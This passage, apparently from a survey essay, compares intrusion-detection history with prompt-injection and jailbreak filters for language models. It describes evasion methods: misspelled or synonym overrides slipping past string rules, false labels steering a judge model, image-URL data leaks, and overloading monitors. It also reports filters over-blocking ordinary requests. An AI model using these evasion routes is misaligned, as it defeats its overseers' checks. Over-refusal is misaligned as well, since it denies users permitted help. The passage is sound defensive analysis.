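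| Server can be made to stop working | 3 | Varies |

(The remaining bulletin described a possible leak of information.)

Only about a quarter were easy, but these 12 were the only ones that a worm could have used. The hard cases often involved scripts, small programs that a web page sends to the browser. A script can produce the same effect in so many ways that the filter might have to run it in a simulation to find out what it does.

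Another drawback of these filters is that a rule describing a flaw exactly reveals its location to attackers more clearly than a patch does. Wang and colleagues therefore expected users to have less time to install a filter than a patch before attackers learned from it how to exploit the flaw.

### Automatic signatures

A worm can spread much faster than people can write rules, so researchers tried to generate rules automatically. Early systems collected samples of an attack and looked for strings that the samples shared and normal traffic lacked. These systems failed on polymorphic worms, which change their code with each copy.

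Polygraph, a system from 2005, looked for several short strings that stayed constant while the rest of a worm's code changed from copy to copy. But an attacker could plant false patterns in the samples Polygraph learned from, so that it looked for strings that later copies would not contain. In 2007, Song and colleagues concluded that modelling self-modifying code as a class was probably intractable with known statistical methods or string signatures.

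In 2006, Brumley, Newsome and colleagues, in *Towards Automatic Generation of Vulnerability-Based Signatures*, used the attack sample only to locate the flaw. They then analysed the program to work out which other inputs would trigger it. In their definition, a vulnerability consists of a program P and a condition c that makes its behaviour unsafe, such as writing outside the memory it has reserved. If T(P, x) is the sequence of instructions that P carries out on input x, the set of all exploits is

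L = {x : T(P, x) satisfies c}.

A perfect signature matches every input in L and no others, without running P. In the paper's toy example, a program reserves four bytes for a web address that follows "g" or "G" and any number of spaces. Every exploit therefore consists of "g" or "G", any number of spaces, and at least five characters that aren't spaces. This one pattern covers an unlimited number of exploits.

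A signature can take three forms. The most exact is a reduced copy of the program with a check for the vulnerability condition c built in, but it may never finish running. Checking a set of logical formulas always finishes, but the formulas have to approximate the program's loops. Regular expressions are the fastest and least exact form, because they cannot count or verify a checksum. A theorem about computation implies that only the first form can avoid both missed attacks and false alarms in every case. Brumley and colleagues chose to avoid false alarms and accept some missed attacks.

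One prototype generated a signature, in the form of a regular expression, from a single exploit of a small web server in just over a second. Another signature, for a flaw in the BIND name server, raised no false alarms on a million real requests.

But each of these signatures covered only the route that the sample took through the program. The signature for the web server matched only requests that began with "get", although an attacker could also reach the flaw with "head". The method can cover more routes, but the prototype could do this only for functions of moderate size. Caballero, Liang and colleagues later wrote that generated signatures still had limited coverage and that small variations of an exploit could often evade them. Their tool, Elcano, was designed to capture many more of the routes to a flaw.

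All of this assumes that someone can state the condition c. Brumley and colleagues take c as given, which is reasonable for memory errors because the same definition applies to every program. Such a condition is much harder to find for a language model.

### Secret rules

Vendors often kept their rules secret, partly to stop competitors from copying them and partly because they believed secrecy made evasion harder. Mutz and colleagues tested that belief on RealSecure, which they describe as the most widely used commercial system at the time. Its vendor had compiled the rules into the program instead of storing them in a readable file.

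The researchers nevertheless recovered the checks behind several alerts and used them to get the Apache attack past RealSecure. Its main rule for this attack was better than Snort's because it compared the size of each chunk with a limit. The rule described the flaw correctly, but it missed the attack because RealSecure and Apache parsed a slightly malformed request differently.

Mutz and colleagues conclude that secrecy gives only limited protection. They tested one commercial product, and its maker had made no obvious attempt to disguise the code, so better-hidden rules might have taken longer to uncover. Their work also required considerable skill. Secrecy may well delay an attacker, but a defender who relies on it can't easily tell when it has stopped working.

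### Rules for prompts

Rules for prompts have developed much as network rules did, from blocklists of words and phrases to regular expressions and then to rule languages that combine several kinds of test.

The template that fr0gger gives in *NOVA* has a description and four working parts:

| Part of the rule | What the analyst writes |
|---|---|
| Keywords | Exact strings or regular expressions |
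| Semantics | A phrase, and how similar in meaning the prompt must be, for example 0.6 |
| Language model | A question about the prompt, and a threshold for the answer, for example 0.7 |
| Condition | How to combine the results, for example with "or" |

The condition that joins the three tests matters as much as the tests themselves. With "or", the rule flags a prompt that meets any of them, so the false alarms of all three add up. Using "and" reduces false alarms, but an attacker can then evade the rule by getting past only one test. Snort rules have this weakness because all their options must match.

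NOVA is still in beta, and its documentation contains no measurements. Nabeel (2026) presented a similar library, SCIARA, in the conference talk *Detecting GenAI Threats at Scale with YARA-Like Semantic Rules* and reported that it cost about 98% less than sending everything to a language model.

### Three tools compared

Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, measured how well rules work alongside other methods. They tested three open-source tools, LLM Guard, Vigil and Rebuff, on prompt leaks, which are injections that make a model reveal its system prompt. They built a chatbot that answers questions about documents. They then wrote 11,000 attacks that worked on it, 1,000 for each of 11 techniques or combinations, and also used 1,000 harmless prompts.

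| Tool | Methods | Attacks detected | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | Classifier | 99.9% | 12.7% |
| Rebuff, with repairs | String rules, stored attacks, language model judge, canary word | 98.1% | 3.4% |
| Vigil | String rules, stored attacks, classifier, canary word | 83.8% | 0% |
| The researchers' own combination | Parts of Vigil and Rebuff | 98.1% | 1.6% |

The string rules did worst of the main methods. Vigil's rules look for instructions to disregard earlier instructions. Three of the 11 groups of attacks contained these in plain spelling, so the researchers expected the rules to detect 27.3% of the attacks. The rules detected 24.8% because they didn't list one verb that some of the attacks used. Rebuff's string rules detected 33% but missed the same verb.

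However, the rules raised no false alarms. Rebuff's rules flagged none of the harmless prompts. Vigil's rules cannot have flagged any either, because Vigil raised an alarm whenever a rule matched, and it never raised a false one.

LLM Guard and Vigil used the same classifier, so the large difference in their results came mostly from how they used its score. At the recommended threshold, Vigil's classifier alone detected 98.6% of the attacks and flagged 5% of the harmless prompts. But Vigil ignored the classifier unless the prompt also resembled a stored attack. This removed the false alarms, but it also meant that Vigil could miss a new attack even if the classifier recognised it. Gakh and Bahsi advise against this pairing.

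Rebuff's figures depend on two changes the researchers made. The judge sometimes followed the attack and returned text instead of a score, which made the software fail, so they treated every such failure as an attack. They also added an instruction that told the model how to treat the canary word. The canary check originally detected at most 1% of any group, and with the instruction it detected between 41% and 94%.

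These results are probably better than a developer should expect in practice. The researchers chose several thresholds using the same prompts they then used to measure the tools. The attacks were also all of one type, and none had been adapted to any of the tools.

### Adding a new attack

The same study gives some evidence on how well a filter can be updated after a new attack appears. The researchers added attacks with disguised spelling to Rebuff's store and measured its detection rate again:

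| Kind of attack | Detected before | Detected after |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised spelling | 71.8% | 99.7% |
| Long runs of repeated characters | 71.2% | 75.9% |
| Plain request for the system prompt | 91.4% | 92.7% |

The store then detected almost every attack of the kind that the researchers had added, without flagging more harmless prompts, but it improved little on the other two kinds. Matching prompts against stored examples thus catches more variations of an attack than a string rule does, but it still mostly detects the kinds of attack already in the store.

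An operator can add examples within minutes, much as Snort's users could add a rule, but finding out about the attack takes longer. Snort's users could start from a published exploit, but an injection in one company's email may never become public. Rebuff's automatic updates rely on the canary check, so with the original check they would have added very few of these attacks.

### Looking for the condition

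Rules still reliably stop an attack that someone repeats unchanged, as they did in 1999. They are fast and need almost no compute, and an analyst can explain every match. Many attackers copy published prompts, so a filter with a few hundred rules can reduce the number of inputs that slower methods have to check.

For language models, it is much harder to write a rule that matches the vulnerability instead of a particular exploit. An equivalent of the Slammer rule would need a condition that every prompt injection meets and ordinary text doesn't, and nobody has found one. Checking whether the text contains an instruction isn't enough, because recipes, contracts and most emails from a manager contain instructions too. A narrower condition, that the text contains an instruction the model will follow against its user's wishes, is correct, but no one can tell from the text whether it holds.

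The prompt for Rebuff's judge uses a label to mark where the text under inspection begins, and an attacker can include a false label to make the judge score something else. Gakh and Bahsi considered removing that label from the input, but noted that an attacker could use another label with a similar meaning, which the model would probably treat the same way. A rule against this attack would have to cover any number of synonyms, unlike a rule for SQL Server, where the memory has one fixed size.

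Prompts resemble the scripts that Wang and colleagues found hard to filter in 2004, since both are written in a flexible language that the receiving program interprets. The most exact signature in Brumley and colleagues' scheme is effectively a copy of the program it protects. The equivalent for a language model agent would be to run a copy of the agent on each input, with simulated tools, and see what the copy does. This might catch many attacks, but it would take a lot of computation, and the real agent could still behave differently from the copy.

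The approach does carry over to the ordinary software around the model. Suppose a chat application automatically loads any image whose web address appears in the model's answer. An injection can make the model write an address that points to the attacker's server and contains private data, and loading the image then sends the data there. However the attacker words the injection, the attack works only if the answer contains an image address on a server whose requests the attacker can read. A rule that allows images only from a few trusted servers blocks every exploit of this flaw, provided those servers don't pass the data on.

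One can extend this approach to an agent's actions. Brumley and colleagues' condition c describes what a program does, and an agent's tool calls also form a record that ordinary software can check. A developer might define an email assistant's unsafe condition as reading a message from a stranger and then sending private data to an address that the user has not approved. Any injection that steals mail this way has to meet the condition, whatever its language or disguise. The monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested also did best when they judged the agent's actions, although those monitors were language models rather than fixed rules.

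This is the best argument for a partial equivalent, and it seems strong for harms that a developer can name in advance. However, an input filter can't apply such a rule, because the action comes after the model has read the text. The developer has to run the check where the agent uses its tools, along with any other limits enforced there. The rule also misses an injection that causes harm only through what the assistant says, such as a false summary of a contract. Some honest requests also meet the condition, as when a user asks the assistant to send an invoice to a new accountant whose address is in a message from a stranger.

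## Learned detectors, similarity scores and false alarms

People can write a rule for an attack only if they know about the attack or the flaw it exploits. An anomaly detector doesn't need that knowledge because it only compares activity with a profile of what is normal, so researchers hoped it would catch new attacks. Work on anomaly detection began around 1980, and the problems it encountered are relevant to the classifiers that now protect language models.

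### Learning what is normal

One such detector, pH, runs on the computer it protects and watches system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system to do things like open a file or start another program. As Wagner and Soto explain in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2002), pH first records every sequence of six consecutive calls that a program makes while nobody is attacking it. It then checks each new sequence against this record. If m of the last 128 sequences are not in the record, pH delays the program by 2ᵐ units of time, so one unfamiliar sequence causes little delay, but 20 nearly halt the program.

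The method works because many attacks make a program do things it otherwise never would. If a mail program writes to a file, starts accepting network connections and launches a second program, one right after another, several of those runs will probably be missing from the record.

PAYL does something similar with network traffic. It counts how often each byte value occurs in a payload and compares the counts with the average for normal packets of the same length sent to the same port. The machine code in an attack usually has a different mix of bytes from a web request. This made PAYL a promising way to detect polymorphic attacks, because their copies differ from normal traffic even though they also differ from one another.

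Both detectors reduce an input x to some features f(x) and react if

d(f(x), N) > θ,

where N is the record of normal behaviour, d measures the distance from it and θ is a threshold. An attacker who wants to escape detection needs an attack whose features lie close to N, and can freely change anything that f leaves out.

### Attacks shaped to look normal

Wagner and Soto trained pH for two days on a file server and confirmed that it detected a published exploit. They then found what they called a mimicry attack, a sequence of system calls with a similarly harmful effect in which every run of six was already in pH's record. Because no run was missing, pH would have accepted the sequence at any threshold.

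pH ignored the details of each system call, which helped the attacker. It could not distinguish reading a shared library from writing to the password file, because both begin by opening a file. Wagner and Soto advised designers to check such details and to keep the record of normal behaviour as small and precise as possible, since every unnecessary entry gives an attacker more behaviour to imitate.

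They acknowledged that their evidence was narrow. They tried only one exploit of one program, and they had to alter what it did. They checked the new sequence against a stricter detector related to pH but did not run a finished attack on a protected machine. They thought this established that the risk existed, but not how large it was.

Four years later, Fogla, Sharif and colleagues reported a similar result for PAYL in *Polymorphic Blending Attacks* (2006). They matched a real exploit's byte statistics to those of normal traffic, and the modified exploit evaded detection. In their scenario, the attacker knows which detector the target uses but not its exact threshold, and already controls a computer that exchanges ordinary traffic with the target. They argue that a fast network monitor has time to compute only simple statistics, which an attacker can match in many ways.

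Fogla and colleagues also point out that other kinds of detector might still catch such an attack, including filters based on a vulnerability, such as the length check against the Slammer worm.

Mimicry is probably easier against a language model's input filter than against a network intrusion detector. A network exploit usually has to contain something that normal traffic doesn't, and the attacker has to work to hide it, but a prompt injection can consist entirely of ordinary sentences. Counting characters per token, for instance, finds disguised text but not an instruction in plain English.

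### Why machine learning did worse here than elsewhere

By 2010 researchers had published many anomaly detectors, but few network operators used them. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why machine learning had done much better at recommending products, reading printed characters and filtering spam.

Their main answer is that anomaly detection is a poor fit for machine learning, which is good at recognising things that resemble its training examples. A spam filter learns from large collections of both spam and ordinary mail, and assigns each new message to the class it resembles more. An anomaly detector has examples only of normal behaviour and has to treat everything else as suspicious. This works only if the training data cover all normal behaviour, which Sommer and Paxson considered unrealistic for networks. Traffic varies enormously even without attacks, and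 new programs and habits keep appearing.

Errors are also more serious in intrusion detection than in book recommendation. A reader can ignore a bad recommendation, but a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack may do serious damage. An anomaly detector flags only that something is unusual, so the analyst still has to find out whether it is harmful, a difficulty that Sommer and Paxson call the semantic gap.

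Sommer and Paxson also found that detectors were hard to evaluate. Companies rarely share recordings of their traffic because these contain private data, so many researchers relied on two related public datasets that were about ten years old and partly artificial. Sommer and Paxson still thought machine learning could be useful. They advised researchers to choose a narrow task, find out what the detector has actually learned, and examine its errors closely.

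Some of these objections are weaker for language model filters. Developers can collect or generate large numbers of labelled attacks, so a prompt classifier does the kind of sorting machine learning is good at. A model used as a judge can also explain its decision in words, which narrows the semantic gap if the explanation is accurate. However, the classifier only partly fulfils the original hope of detecting new kinds of attack, because it learns what attacks look like and may miss one that looks different.

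The objection about diversity is, if anything, stronger for language models. People ask a general assistant about almost anything, in any style, so an unusual input is weak evidence of an attack. Anomaly detection seems more promising for narrow inputs. If a weather tool normally returns a place, a temperature and a wind speed, a paragraph of prose in its output is suspicious even if no one has seen that text before.

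### Similarity to stored attacks

A filter that compares inputs with stored attacks flags whatever is too close to one of them, which is the opposite of how anomaly detection works. If its cosine similarity threshold is 0.8, it flags any text whose embedding is within about 37 degrees of a stored attack's.

Similarity scoring can catch a reworded attack that string matching would miss. The string rules in Vigil and Rebuff missed attacks because one verb was missing from the rules. An encoder places synonyms close together, so replacing one with another changes the similarity only a little. With a multilingual encoder, a stored attack in English may also match its translation.

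Adding an attack to the store can raise an input's highest similarity score but never lower it. A growing store therefore catches more attacks but can also flag more harmless text, unless the operator raises the threshold or deletes old entries.

A more basic difficulty is that the encoder may measure the wrong kind of similarity. Suppose, as a simplification, that it compares texts by topic and by intent, and gives topic a weight w between 0 and 1. The similarity of two texts is then

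w × (similarity in topic) + (1 − w) × (similarity in intent).

Suppose w, the weight on topic, is 0.9 and the store contains one attack, which tries to make an email assistant forward private messages. A warning to staff about this attack has the same topic but the opposite intent, so it scores 1 for topic and 0 for intent, giving a similarity of 0.9. An attack with the same intent but an unrelated topic, such as a travel booking, has a similarity of 0.1. At a threshold of 0.8, the filter blocks the warning and passes the travel attack. Any threshold low enough to catch the travel attack would also block the warning.

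Real encoders don't divide so neatly, but Damianakis and Psounis provide some evidence on whether a different encoder would help. They grouped attack templates by how close their embeddings were and compared the groups with their own classification of how each attack works. When they instructed the encoder to represent how a prompt was constructed instead of the request it contained, the groups' agreement with the classification was about halfway between chance and a perfect match. Without the instruction, agreement was clearly lower.

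So an operator can reduce the influence of topic without training a new encoder. But the experiment compared attacks only with other attacks, so it doesn't show that the instructed encoder can distinguish an attack from a harmless text that quotes or describes it.

### Trained classifiers and model judges

A trained classifier doesn't depend on a prompt's closeness to any single stored attack, but it may still do badly on attacks unlike its training examples. In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, Le, Goh and Tang (2026) of GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, tested several kinds of detector on 929 prompts. They took 770 harmless prompts from Singapore's public service chatbots, deliberately including some that resembled attacks, such as complicated instructions to reformat a document. The other 159 were attacks that an automated system had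 refined against such chatbots.

| Detector | Kind | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | Small classifier | 16% | 4.8% | 0.04 |
| ProtectAI | Small classifier | 40% | 17.3% | 0.04 |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B) | Specialised language model | 54% | 9.6% | 1.00 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Specialised language model | 74% | 1.9% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | Judge | 87% | 3.9% | 1.52 |
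| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | Judge | 92% | 4.8% | 2.02 |
| GPT-5 mini | Judge | 83% | 1.9% | 2.67 |
| GPT-5.1 | Judge | 79% | 0.4% | 4.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Judge | 89% | 3.6% | 5.88 |

(The paper gives precision, the share of alarms that are real. The share of harmless prompts flagged follows from that and the number of prompts.)

The small classifiers did badly. Prompt Guard missed five attacks in six, and ProtectAI's classifier flagged about one harmless prompt in six. The judges caught far more attacks but took between 1.4 and 5.9 seconds, compared with 0.04 seconds for the small classifiers on a laptop chip. GovTech uses the judge built on Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite for its public chatbots.

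The judges were general-purpose models with a detailed prompt. The model has to look past any fictional, academic or technical framing and identify the core request. It then assigns the request to a category, makes a provisional decision, argues against that decision and gives a final verdict with a level of confidence. On every model they tried, Le and colleagues got better results with this prompt than with one from OpenAI's Guardrails library, which has the model give a verdict directly. Switching on the models' own extended reasoning made the results worse.

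They also took a weighted average of several judges' scores. The best combination of three reached an F1 of 0.901, compared with 0.880 for GPT-5.1 alone. F1 combines precision with the share of attacks caught. Most combinations of three or more did worse than a smaller group drawn from the same judges, and adding a fourth judge never helped.

The comparison somewhat favours the judges, because the same researchers wrote the judges' prompt and built the test, which includes the kinds of framing that the prompt warns about. The attacks were aimed at chatbots, not at the detectors, so none of the detectors faced an adaptive attacker.

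The paper's result for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails looks like a mistake. The filter reportedly flagged 767 of the 770 harmless prompts but only 59 of the 159 attacks. If its verdicts were recorded the wrong way round, it actually caught 63% of the attacks and flagged 0.4% of the harmless prompts, which is much more plausible.

Judges can also differ in how long they examine a prompt. Xu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Context Injection*, compared a guard model that reads the prompt once with an agent that can run several tools on it before deciding. The tools extract names and relationships, search for known patterns and run other classifiers. Either guard can block a prompt or pass it on with a short safety report attached. The table shows how often five kinds of jailbreak succeeded against Qwen3-Thinking, a model that reasons before it answers:

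| Kind of jailbreak | No guard | One-pass guard | Agent using DeepSeek-V3.2 | Agent using gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals to authority through citations | 82% | 20% | 7% | 25% |
| Disguised request | 98% | 67% | 1% | 15% |
| Story in one message | 75% | 46% | 7% | 26% |
| Story over several messages | 100% | 69% | 54% | 50% |
| Attack on the model's reasoning | 88% | 70% | 54% | 27% |

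In one case, a request for help with identity theft was worded as teaching material. The one-pass guard labelled it safe, apparently because of that wording. The agent labelled it suspicious when it used DeepSeek and blocked it when it used gpt-oss-20b. But neither model was consistently better, and about half of the stories told over several messages still got past both.

These success rates probably overstate the harm. Xu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no sign of a refusal. They also had another model rate each answer from 1, for a safe reply, to 5, for full compliance with the harmful request. With no guard, 82% of the citation attacks counted as successes, but the answers to them averaged 1.00. The paper also gives no false positive rates, so a guard could look better simply because it blocked more of everything.

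### Blocking harmless text

A filter over-blocks when it stops people with ordinary purposes, often because its classifier has learned to react to words such as "ignore" or "override", which occur often in attacks but also in normal instructions. Le and colleagues argue that popular public test sets hide this fault. Their harmless examples are often greetings or simple factual questions, so a classifier that only looks for suspicious words can score well.

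The judges' instructions can cause over-blocking too. Under GovTech's prompt, a question about how to recognise phishing emails is acceptable, but a request to explain how phishing works counts as an attack unless it contains some sign of a defensive purpose. Plenty of people would make that request after reading about phishing in the news.

False positives affect some users more than others. For example, the probe that Google's researchers selected for Gemini flagged harmless security questions almost ten times as often as harmless coding prompts. The false positive rate across all traffic can therefore be very low even when the filter regularly interrupts security staff or chemistry teachers, who have good reasons to discuss the subjects it is meant to detect.

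### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers show how far a developer can reduce over-blocking with enough training data, and how much reporting the over-blocking matters. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that get detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a field. They reasoned that a novice who wanted to make a weapon would need reliable help with many steps, so an attack that worked on one question would be of limited use.

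They began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifiers should block and allow. For chemical weapons, it prohibits help with acquiring restricted chemicals and permits explanations of school chemistry. A language model without safety training wrote questions and answers for both categories. The researchers then translated and reworded these, and applied known jailbreak techniques to them. They also had a model generate new attacks, and added a large pool of harmless text. When a new threat appears, a developer can edit the list and generate new training data.

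One classifier reads the input and another reads the output as the model produces it. Both are fine-tuned language models. The input classifier also learns to block attempts to set up a code with the model, because a coded answer might get past a classifier that reads only the output.

The output classifier estimates, after each token, whether the complete answer will turn out to be harmful. If the full answer has T tokens and label y (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), and pₖ is the estimate after k tokens, training minimises

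λ · L + Σₖ error(y, pₖ), for k = 1 to T,

where L is the usual loss for predicting the next token and λ sets its weight. The classifier thus learns to recognise a harmful answer from its beginning. If an estimate exceeds the threshold, the system stops the answer at once. It can't resume later, so for much of the training the researchers gradually replaced pₖ with the highest estimate up to that point.

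A bounty program offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a prototype. About 183 of the 405 people invited took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They knew how the system was built and tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. None of their 113 reports answered all ten with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. No participant got answers in full detail to more than six, even across several reports.

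One report did seem to contain a universal jailbreak, but the output classifier had detected it. A programming error in the surrounding software had let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier raised an alarm.

However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. This makes its success against the participants much less impressive, because a filter that blocked everything would have done even better against them.

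The next version had a longer list of permitted content, more varied training data and new thresholds. Its classifiers used a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and it covered only chemical weapons. The researchers tested it on 5,681 automatically generated jailbreaks that used techniques absent from the training data. The guarded model refused over 95% of them, compared with 14% without the classifiers. On 5,000 ordinary conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. They also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. A successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, was designed to use less compute.

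Sharma and colleagues found a larger rise in refusals for questions about chemistry. They also set the thresholds using their collection of jailbreaks, which apparently included the held-out ones, so the 95% figure may be slightly too high. This version was not tested in the contest, so the 0.38-point figure comes from a different system than the one people attacked for thousands of hours.

With ordinary safety training alone, the model gave harmful answers to about 14% of a sample of the contest prompts. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. The drop to 2% is a strong result for the input classifier, although the participants had written the prompts to get past both classifiers together, and many had changed the meaning of the questions in the attempt.

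### When attacks are rare

Even a low false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, explains why with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who test positive greatly outnumber the sick. The base-rate fallacy is people's tendency to forget how rare the disease is.

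For a detector, let r be the share of inputs that are attacks, t the share of attacks it catches and f its false positive rate. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an alarm is real is

P = r·t / (r·t + (1 − r)·f).

Axelsson imagined a small site whose computers recorded a million events a day. It had two intrusions a day, each affecting about ten records, so about 2 in 100,000 records came from an intrusion. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, only two thirds of its alarms would be real at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected that people would then ignore the alarms.

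Lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% had little effect on the share of alarms that were real, which would still be 58% with one false positive per 100,000 events. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detection system, and doubted that even detectors based on explicit rules could get it low enough. Axelsson acknowledged that the assumed number of intrusions was a guess.

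The same calculation applies to prompts. Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day, of which 100 are attacks, and its filter catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless prompts. The filter will raise 95 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. If the false positive rate falls to 0.05%, there are about 500 false alarms and 16% of alarms are real. For half of the alarms to be real, the filter would have to flag no more than about one harmless prompt in 10,500.

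This is why precision on a test set is a poor guide to precision in use. In GovTech's test, 97.7% of the GPT-5.1 judge's alarms were real attacks, but attacks made up 17% of the prompts. If the judge had the same error rates on traffic with one attack in 10,000 prompts, about 2% of its alarms would be real. That figure is uncertain because it is based on three false alarms, and everyday prompts may be easier to classify than those in the test.

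In the example, only five of the roughly 990,000 prompts that pass the filter are attacks. This is reassuring but not very informative, because the average prompt was almost certainly harmless before the filter checked it.

### False alarms in long tasks

A filter that works well in a chatbot can be unusable in an agent, because an agent may read hundreds of tool results in one task and a false alarm about any of them can interrupt it. The risk adds up as it does when a filter checks several versions of one text. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 200 harmless results is about 87% at a false positive rate of 1% and about 10% at 0.05%. To interrupt only one harmless task in 100, the filter would need a rate of about 0.005%.

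The false alarms are unlikely to be independent. Pages from one website often share layout and phrases, so a filter that wrongly flags one page may flag many. The share of interrupted tasks is therefore smaller than these figures suggest, but the affected tasks may fail every time someone runs them. Tasks in which an agent works on a security company's documents would probably be among them.

The unit of a published rate also matters. The rise of 0.38 percentage points for Anthropic's second version is measured over whole conversations with a chatbot. An equally low rate per message or per tool result can lead to many more interruptions.

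### When attacks are common or false alarms are cheap

The base-rate problem shrinks quickly as attacks become more common. For a filter that catches 95% of attacks, the share of alarms that are real is:

| Share of inputs that are attacks | With 1% false positives | With 0.05% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% | 66% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 99.5% |

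Few services know which row of the table applies to them, and the row can change during an attack. An operator can also move down the table by applying a strict filter only to inputs that are more likely to be attacks, such as emails from unknown senders or messages from accounts that have already triggered alarms.

How much a low share of real alarms matters depends on what happens after an alarm. Axelsson assumed that a security officer with other duties would look into each one. An input filter usually blocks the text automatically, so the cost falls on the user, who may only have to rephrase a question. If a missed attack costs M and a false alarm costs F, blocking is worthwhile when

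P · M > (1 − P) · F.

In the example with 1% false positives, blocking is justified if a missed attack does at least 105 times as much harm as a false alarm. With 0.05% false positives, the threshold is about 5 times as much harm. Blocking could well be justified even at 1% if the attack would empty a company's mailbox and a false alarm only delays one reply. It would be harder to justify for a chatbot that can do no more harm than give a rude reply.

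A developer can also choose a less disruptive response than blocking. The filter might send a flagged prompt to a slower judge, as the combined system for Gemini does, or let the agent continue without permission to send email. If a judge with the same error rates checked the 10,000 or so alarms in the example, about 90 real and 100 false ones would remain. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the judge's errors are independent of the filter's, when a harmless prompt that one detector flags is more likely to be flagged by another.

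A system can also delay its response. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* addresses the same dilemma, that acting on every signal is expensive but ignoring signals makes the detector useless, by proposing rules for how long to wait. Waiting suits a monitor that follows a user over time, but it is riskier with an agent that may send the data out in its next step.

Asking the user to confirm an action also seems to do little harm, but only if the user still reads the question. Axelsson expected a security officer to learn to ignore a detector whose alarms were mostly false, and mentioned old advice that the time to get past a burglar alarm is during the day, when the staff are used to hearing it go off.

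## Overload, cost and abuse of the filter's own responses

Staff who learn to ignore a monitor's alarms have in effect switched it off. An attacker can disable it more directly, by crashing it or giving it more work than it can handle. The attacker then doesn't need to disguise the real attack, because nothing is inspecting it.

### Running out of resources

Ptacek and Newsham list four resources that an attacker can exhaust: processor time, memory, disk space and network bandwidth. A monitor is more vulnerable to exhaustion than the servers behind it because each server handles only its own traffic, while the monitor reads all the traffic and has to simulate how each server would process it. It even processes packets addressed to computers that don't exist.

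Many systems of the time kept a packet's fragments in a simple list and searched the whole list whenever another fragment arrived. An attacker who sends many tiny fragments makes the list longer and every search slower. Newly captured packets wait in a buffer during these searches, and when it fills, the operating system discards packets that the monitor has never read.

A monitor can run out of memory in a similar way. Dropping inactive connections frees memory, but a monitor that drops them too slowly still runs out, and one that drops them too soon loses records it needs. An attacker can also fill the disk with trivial log entries so that the monitor can't record a serious one. On some networks, an attacker can flood only the monitor with packets and keep the path to the target clear.

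### Inputs that trigger the slowest case

An attacker can overload a program without flooding it with traffic if the program is far slower on some inputs than on others. Crosby and Wallach (2003) demonstrated this on Bro in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*. Bro kept records in hash tables, which use a formula called a hash function to assign each record to a numbered bucket. Normally each bucket holds only a few records, so finding one is quick. If an attacker chooses records that all land in the same bucket, the program has to search one long list, and adding n records takes about n² steps instead of n.

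Bro's hash function was so simple that such records were easy to compute. On the researchers' test machine, Bro normally processed about 1,200 connection requests a second, but only 24 under attack. A stream of 16 kilobits per second, less than a dial-up modem could send, made it drop up to 71% of its traffic. Bro was only looking for port scans in this test, and the researchers expected a monitor with more tasks to use more memory and processor time.

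The proposed fix was universal hashing. The program picks its hash function at random when it starts, so an attacker can't predict which records will collide. In a test meant to resemble network use, a fast version of universal hashing handled 33 megabytes a second, compared with 50 for a simple function like Bro's.

Snort had a different slow case, which Smith, Estan and Jha (2006), in *Backtracking Algorithmic Complexity Attacks Against a NIDS*, found in its rule matching. A rule may require several strings in a certain order. If a later condition fails, Snort goes back, tries the next occurrence of an earlier string and checks everything after it again. With n₁ occurrences of the first string, n₂ of the second and n₃ of the third, it may check the condition that follows them

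n₁ × n₂ × n₃

times before it gives up. About 8% of the roughly 3,800 rules were open to this to some degree. The worst made Snort 1.5 million times slower than on average traffic.

To test whether this would hide a real attack, the researchers sent 300 copies of a known exploit past Snort in five minutes, along with occasional packets designed to slow it down:

| Slowing packets | Exploits detected |
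|---|---|
| None | 300 of 300 |
| Two every 60 seconds | 220 |
| Two every 15 seconds | 6 |
| One every 5 seconds | 4 |
| One every 3 seconds | 0 |
| One every 3 seconds, after the repair | 300 |

One packet every three seconds is 4 kilobits per second. Snort showed no sign of trouble apart from heavy processor use and an occasional port scan warning.

The repair, called memoization, makes Snort record each condition it has tried at each position so that it never repeats a combination. In a small example from the paper, this and two further improvements cut the number of checks from 43 to 5. The attacks the researchers measured then slowed Snort by a factor of 4 to 8.5, and memory use rose by less than 0.1%. Snort's developers adopted the repair, and the vulnerability database GCVE (2007) lists versions before 2.6.1 as affected.

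String rules for prompts can have the same fault, since many regular expression libraries backtrack. A filter that tests 93 expressions on four versions of each input runs 372 searches, and one badly written expression could stall it. Some matchers avoid backtracking by reading each character once, though they may need much more memory.

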